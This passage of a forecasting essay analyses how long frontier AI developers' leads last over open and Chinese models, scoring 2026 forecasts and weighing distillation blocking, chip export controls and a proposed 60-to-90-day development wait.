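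Zhipu achieved the match partly by training GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks. That counts against Citizen Hacker's assumption that hacking ability follows from general reasoning and that an open model would therefore have to close the reasoning gap first. It also makes the match weaker evidence of equal ability overall. In an Epoch AI test published in October, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions that people were still using, at about $1,000 each. But the fixes showed where the flaws were, whereas Mythos Preview had found unknown flaws itself. Carrying out long attacks may also be a separate skill. According to Citizen Hacker, Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in April. Kimi K3 got only about halfway through one on average in July.

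#### General ability

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, above Fable 5, so by this measure an open model had passed Mythos Preview's general level by the time Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. That was 211 days, or 6.9 months, after Mythos Preview's launch. It was 8.3 months after staff had access, well within Lambert's range. The forecast from the analysts in Fortune's report was at least two months too late. scaling01's date for Moonshot was seven weeks too late, and the match came three days before the 90% interval began.

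These verdicts depend on the choice of stand-in and index. On SemiAnalysis's composite, Kimi K3 had already passed Fable 5 in July. scaling01's forecasts are for the ECI, where Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to reach 161, and they are still unresolved. Settling them also requires deciding what Mythos Preview's score is, because 161 is a converted score.

General ability and hacking ability don't have to advance together. Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to hack. Moonshot, by contrast, measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before release, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). A lag in dangerous skills can therefore reflect a developer's choice, which neither a trend nor an average of past lags can predict.

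| Forecast | What it predicted | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert, April | 6 to 18 months from inside the laboratory to an open model | Hacking: about 6 months. General: about 8 months on the Progress Index |
| Citizen Hacker, April | At least 85% likely that CyberGym's 83.1% falls by the end of 2026 | Correct: GLM-5.3 in August |
| Citizen Hacker, April | 85% likely that all three tests fall by the end of 2026 | Pending until 31 December |
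| Dborin, June | No gap on the Intelligence Index by 3 December | Wrong: 11 to 12 points |
| Analysts in Fortune, July | A Chinese model at Fable 5's level in early 2027 | Too late: November at the latest on the Progress Index |
| scaling01, July | Moonshot at 161 on the ECI on 23 December | Pending; seven weeks too late on the Progress Index |
| scaling01, July | Zhipu at 161 on the ECI on 31 December | Pending |
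| scaling01, July | Best Chinese model at 161 on the ECI on 7 March 2027 | Pending; four months too late on the Progress Index |

A simple way to score a forecast such as Citizen Hacker's 85% is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. If open models pass all three tests by 31 December, the score will be 0.02, and if they don't, it will be 0.72. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way.

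### Trends and plain base rates

Extrapolating a follower's progress towards a fixed score is safer than extrapolating a shrinking gap. Suppose a follower is 9 points behind and gains 20 points a year. It will reach the frontier's current score in 5.4 months, however fast the frontier moves. But when it catches up with the frontier depends on the difference between the two rates. Catching up takes 1.8 years if the frontier gains 15 points a year, and three years if the frontier gains 17. If the frontier gains 20, the follower never catches up. A small error in either rate can therefore change the forecast by a year or more.

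Something like this happened with the Intelligence Index. Dborin's trend line for the gap reached zero in December 2026. A few weeks after Dborin's forecast, scaling01 fitted separate curves to Chinese and American scores on the same index and found that they would cross in late 2027. Dborin compared open models with closed ones and scaling01 compared countries, but the best open models were Chinese and the best closed ones American. On the ECI, scaling01's lines never crossed. By November, the closed frontier had moved well beyond both trends' starting point. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in that month's issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, 13 points above the estimate for Mythos Preview.

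A base rate can also go wrong if it measures something other than what is being forecast. Epoch AI's average lag for early 2026 was four months, and adding that to Mythos Preview's launch date gives early August. On the Progress Index, the match came three months after that. The four-month figure is backward-looking, and the frontier had been moving faster than its followers. Epoch AI also reports the average gap as 8 points on the ECI. At the rates scaling01 measured for Moonshot and Zhipu, a follower needs six to seven months to gain 8 points, which gives a date between early October and early November, close to the actual result. The agreement is partly luck, because those rates weren't available in April and the result comes from a different index.

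Forecasts based on old lags can predict replication too late, as the hacking forecasts show. AISI had found open models six to ten months behind in 2025, which would have put a match with Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027, but GLM-5.3 was available in August 2026. AISI's newer range of four to seven months would have included that date, but it wasn't published until mid-2026. A forecaster should therefore use the most recent lags for the kind of task in question, without assuming that the next lag will be shorter still.

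For a fixed target, the best of these approaches is probably to convert a recent gap in points into months at the follower's own rate and allow several months either way. The evidence for this is limited. Most of the forecasts above are about the same model, so one unusually quick or slow follower would make them all look wrong together, and the ECI forecasts haven't resolved.

A cleaner test will be FutureSearch's question of whether an open model will rank first on a major aggregate leaderboard for at least a quarter of the days in 2027. Extrapolating the narrowing of the gap on the Intelligence Index suggests that one will, while a steady lag of three to five months suggests that one won't, unless the closed developers go that long without releasing a better model.

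## How long does a developer's lead last?

A developer can stay ahead for years even if its rivals copy every one of its methods within months, as long as it keeps finding new ones. At any time, the number of methods that only the leader has is

*N* = *r* × *T*

where *r* is the number of useful methods it finds per month and *T* is the number of months each one stays exclusive. A laboratory that finds two a month and keeps each to itself for six months has twelve exclusive methods. Half a year later, its rivals have copied all twelve, but it has found twelve others. A faster laboratory that finds four a month and keeps each for only three months also has twelve.

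The faster laboratory's rivals, however, know everything it knew three months ago, while the slower laboratory's rivals are six months behind. If discovery and copying both become twice as fast, the lag halves, but rivals still have as many methods left to copy. Shorter lags therefore don't prove that a lead is disappearing.

A lead that depends on rapid discovery is also easier to lose. If both laboratories stopped discovering methods while their rivals kept copying, the slower laboratory would still have six exclusive methods after three months, and the faster one would have none.

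The formula counts a breakthrough like o1's and a minor training trick as one method each. It also ignores followers' discoveries, which leaders can use for free when open developers publish them. According to the essay *America First*, Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques now central to the architecture of American models.

### Hold-back time

In the formula, *T* includes hold-back time, which was 218 days for GPT-4, counted from the end of training, and 42 days for Mythos Preview, counted from when Anthropic's staff first had access. If rivals need six months from the public release to copy a method, a laboratory that finds two methods a month would have about 15 exclusive methods with a 42-day hold-back and 26 with a 218-day hold-back.

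Most customers didn't get a model about as good as Mythos Preview until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February, which makes the delay 114 days, about half as long as GPT-4's. These two cases don't support the objection the researchers were answering, that open models seem to catch up faster only because American laboratories now spend longer on safety tests.

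Counting from private dates makes leads over open models considerably longer:

| Closed model | Open model that matched it | Months from public launch | Months from private date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V2, on the ECI | 14 | 21, from the end of training |
| Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3, on hacking | 4.7 | 6.1, from staff access |
| Mythos Preview | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the Progress Index | 6.9 | 8.3, from staff access |

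Followers also have their models before they release them, which the last column doesn't account for. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before it released the weights, so it had the model at most 5.6 months after Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview. Moonshot must also have had Kimi K3.1 Pro for some time before November. If leads were measured from when the leader had its model to when the follower had its own, they would fall between the two columns, or below both if the follower held its model back longer than the leader did.

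The right start date depends on what the developer uses the lead for. A laboratory that uses a new model in its own research benefits from the first day its staff have it. Customers can't benefit until the public release, and followers usually can't study or distil the model until then either.

When Kimi K3 seemed to catch up in July 2026, scaling01 argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because the law on releasing models with dangerous skills was unclear. Nobody would be talking about catching up, scaling01 wrote, if the two companies had already released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were out by late October, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than both on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. This counts against the argument, but scaling01 considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness and might judge the models differently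 on the ECI.

### Leads between closed developers

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leader can change quickly. GPT-5.2 outscored Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's tests 17 days after Opus 4.5 came out. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, down from every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 213 days before that. If each release took first place, a public lead would now last less than two months on average.

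Leads in a single skill can be longer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The difference suggests that Anthropic led OpenAI by roughly four months, but the intervals overlap.

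An early internal version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, so much of that lead appeared late in the model's development. The lead is clearest in writing attacks on known flaws. Epoch AI found much weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at finding unknown ones. Companies using Mythos Preview reported many more flaws than before, but they had received up to $100 million in credits to look for them.

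A developer can copy a method quickly and still take a long time to get its full benefit. On the ECI, the frontier began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. nostalgebraist (2024, with later additions) points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that only OpenAI's models began improving faster then. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both changes and reached Anthropic later.

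If that's right, OpenAI was largely alone in benefiting from this method for about a year. Yet Anthropic released a reasoning model five months after o1-preview, and may have reproduced the basic idea within weeks. A forecaster who counted only the time from o1-preview to Anthropic's first reasoning model would underestimate OpenAI's lead by more than half. This explanation is tentative because each company has released few models and their scores are noisy.

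American developers as a group have kept their lead for longer than any one of them has, because one American company can lose first place to another without shrinking the country's lead. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

| Lead | Measure | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 over OpenAI | SemiAnalysis's composite score | 17 days |
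| Anthropic over OpenAI, spring 2026 | Epoch AI's hacking index | About 4 months |
| OpenAI over Anthropic in using reinforcement learning for reasoning | Changes of trend on the ECI, as nostalgebraist reads them | About a year |
| American over Chinese developers, since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Closed over open developers, 2025–2026 | Various tests | About 2 to 10 months |

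Not every closed developer is ahead of the open ones. In July 2026, scaling01 found Google behind the best Chinese models on the Intelligence Index.

### What is a month of lead worth?

A month's lead is worth more when progress is faster. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models (models before any fine-tuning) on text from its own codebase. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). By this measure, one month of lead is now worth about as much as seven months were before. A six-month lead would mean a loss lower by 0.078, a reduction that took about three and a half years at the old rate.

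The acceleration may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation for it: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used these up, and a month of lead would lose much of its extra value.

Loss also measures only part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The ECI hasn't shown the same break in trend as loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this difference arises because models vary in how well they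 use longer outputs.

Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a jump on a capability index. Anthropic's models had been gaining 13.6 points a year on the company's own version of the ECI, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, equal to about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only one point above the old trend. The jump may have come mostly from Mythos Preview's size, in which case it is weak evidence of how fast later models will improve.

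Later data suggest that Anthropic did speed up. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) examined a METR graph with a trend of 29 points a year and found that a gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points between two models now represented three weeks of progress, compared with six at the earlier rate. dprkay thinks Mythos brought a substantial jump and then a moderate acceleration.

A lead measured by how long ago the frontier was at the follower's level can shrink because the leader has sped up, even if the follower hasn't. Suppose a follower is 8 points behind on the ECI, the average gap that Epoch AI reports for open models. At OpenAI's rate, which scaling01 estimates at 14.3 points a year, the frontier would have been at the follower's level 6.7 months ago. At Anthropic's rate of 25 points a year, it would have been there 3.8 months ago. The follower has 8 points left to gain in both cases.

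Another way to measure a lead is by the length of the tasks a model can do. scaling01 reports that the length of software tasks models can do, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model with a six-month lead can do tasks 2.8 times as long. If the doubling time fell to two months, a model with the same lead could do tasks eight times as long.

### Does AI-assisted research widen leads?

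Laboratories increasingly use AI models to help develop the next ones, and the effect on leads depends on who gets this help and when. Under the formula, if a leader doubles its rate from two methods a month to four and followers still take six months to copy each one, the leader will have 24 exclusive methods instead of 12. If AI also lets the followers copy each method in three months, the leader will have 12, as before.

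Some evidence suggests that leaders gain a lot. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that AI labour has already made research about twice as fast, and that a shortage of computing power has not cancelled the benefit. Leaders can also use their best models before anyone else, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview.

But once a model is on sale, followers can use it for research too, so the leader's head start lasts only about as long as it holds the model back. Followers also have good models of their own. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for graphics chips, which lets experiments run in less chip time. That might help a laboratory short of chips more than one with plenty.

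Past rates of progress don't settle the question. scaling01 finds that the leading Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index since about autumn 2025. AI help might have contributed, but so could distillation, training for popular benchmarks, or the relative ease of catching up compared with leading. nostalgebraist doubts that coding agents caused Anthropic's acceleration, because OpenAI sped up similarly in 2024, when agents were too weak to explain it.

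The best reason to expect wider leads is that AI researchers, like human ones, need chips to test their ideas. Davidson thinks computing power could become a bottleneck later. In that case, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would gain little from an AI model that doubled its supply of ideas.

### Chips and export controls

Leading closed developers already have far more computing power than most open ones, and the American government is trying to widen the gap. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for Chinese companies to use large clusters of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chinese developers had been renting such clusters because they couldn't import the chips.

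Moonshot is especially exposed to US chip curbs because it trains its models on rented chips abroad. It recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to chips overseas. Because the average wait for the next release is half the interval between releases, this would add about three months to Moonshot's average adoption lag for techniques that need a new flagship model.

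Chinese developers have ways to soften the effect. Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot is trying to rent capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, while Zhipu has started to use its own data centre with Chinese chips. Gul notes that Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Zhipu also says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is correct, better methods have replaced some of the missing computing power.

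### Blocking distillation

Closed developers are also making it harder to train on their models' outputs. In September, Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. These defences seem to be having some effect. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, and one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the safeguards were partly to blame. The new chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later.

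DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that their lag of roughly three to six months could grow to nine if they lost all access to distillation, according to The News International. Their estimate is the source of a widely repeated forecast that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. The headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the nine-month figure without that condition.

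The condition is hard to meet because a cut-off works only if every developer with a strong enough model takes part. Constantin reports that Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models once OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. A nine-month gap would also be within the past range, since Chinese models have at times been up to 14 months behind. DeepSeek's researchers should know better than outsiders how much they depend on distillation, but their estimate was reported second-hand, with no explanation of how they made it.

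Blocking distillation and restricting chips probably work better together. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip* (2026) points out that distillation could undercut the chip controls, because it lets developers draw on capabilities that American companies have already paid to build. Without distillation, a developer needs more computing power to reach the same score, and chip restrictions make that power harder to get. But these measures would lengthen leads in capability much more than leads in methods, because distillation rarely reveals the methods.

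### Restricting access and ceasing to publish

A developer can also withhold a model from most outsiders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so that fewer people can study or distil it. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 still came close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability in less than five months. The restriction may have slowed Zhipu, but it can't have given Anthropic a long lead in hacking.

If open developers stopped publishing their methods, followers would have to work them out. By the earlier estimates for secret methods, this could lengthen the quickest follower's lag by as much as three months for a visible method and by a year or more for a hidden one.

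The open developers would probably lose the most. Suppose six of them each find one useful method every three months. If they publish everything, each gets two new methods a month, as many as the leader in the first example finds alone. If they all stop publishing, each gets only its own method every three months, plus whatever it can reconstruct. China has dozens of developers by Gul's count, so it has a lot to gain from sharing. American companies would also lose something, because they use techniques that Chinese laboratories published.

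### A wait of 60 to 90 days

The length of a lead matters for proposals to slow AI development, because a leader that waits gives its followers time to catch up. In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. At first sight, that would use up a large part of the measured leads:

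| Measured or estimated lead | Length | Share used by 60 days | Share used by 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed over open models on 3 December 2026, Progress Index | 93 days | 65% | 97% |
| Closed over open models in early 2026, ECI | 4 months | 49% | 74% |
| American over Chinese models since 2023, ECI | 7 months | 28% | 42% |
| DeepSeek researchers' estimate without distillation | 9 months | 22% | 33% |

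The table overstates the cost because it treats the wait as a complete halt. Under Amodei's proposal, researchers could keep working with their existing models. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast. During a wait of *w* days, the laboratory falls behind where it would have been by

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

days of progress at the faster speed. If the new model would double the speed of research, a 90-day wait costs 45 days. If it would add only a quarter, the wait costs 18 days. The cost is greatest when the model is most powerful, which is also when the case for waiting is strongest.

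Followers might also slow down if the leader does. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into what developers achieve with domestic chips, talent and data, and what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments and other means. Suppose half of a follower's progress depends on new American models. If the leader paused for 90 days, the follower would make only 45 days of progress, and the lead would shrink by that much. *America First* similarly expects that pacing American laboratories would also slow open models elsewhere.

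How much progress depends on American models is unknown. A follower could keep learning for months from the models already on sale before it ran out of useful outputs, so a short wait might hardly slow it, though a longer one would slow it more.

A laboratory that waited 90 days twice a year, and lost 45 days of progress each time, would lose about a quarter of its annual progress. Anthropic's rate on the ECI would fall from 25 points a year to about 19, still above the 16.2 that scaling01 measured for Zhipu and the 13.8 for Moonshot. But without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's measured rate was only 18.1, which would fall to 13.6, below both. So whether Anthropic would keep its lead with two waits a year depends largely on whether Mythos Preview was a one-off.

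The table omits two other factors that favour the leaders. First, it measures leads from public dates, but the wait concerns what a laboratory does with a model before release, so the time a model is held back should count too. Second, scaling01 points out that a country with more and better chips can run more copies of an equally good model, and run them faster. A follower that caught up in quality during the wait would still get less research out of its model.

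The wait would be hardest for a closed developer to adopt alone. Sixty days is longer than the average time between releases by OpenAI and Anthropic, so a company that waited could lose first place to a rival that didn't. A rule for all American laboratories would largely remove this problem, leaving only the lead over foreign developers at stake. tilmanr and Schaeffer discuss this situation, in which American companies pace themselves without a deal with China. They emphasize distillation because it probably matters a lot and is relatively easy to prevent.

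Anthropic also urged tighter export controls in July 2026 to preserve that lead, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). A longer lead would make waiting safer, but it would also protect Anthropic's business, and nothing would require a company to spend the extra time on safety.

Waiting a fixed number of days also forgoes more progress when the field is moving faster. From 2022 to early 2026, loss fell by about 0.005 every 90 days, while at the later rate it falls by about 0.038. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has instead proposed limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. These limits would take effect sooner if progress sped up. But Kaplan warns that loss alone has drawbacks as a basis for limits, and a laboratory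 could stay within a limit on loss while making its models much more capable through reinforcement learning.
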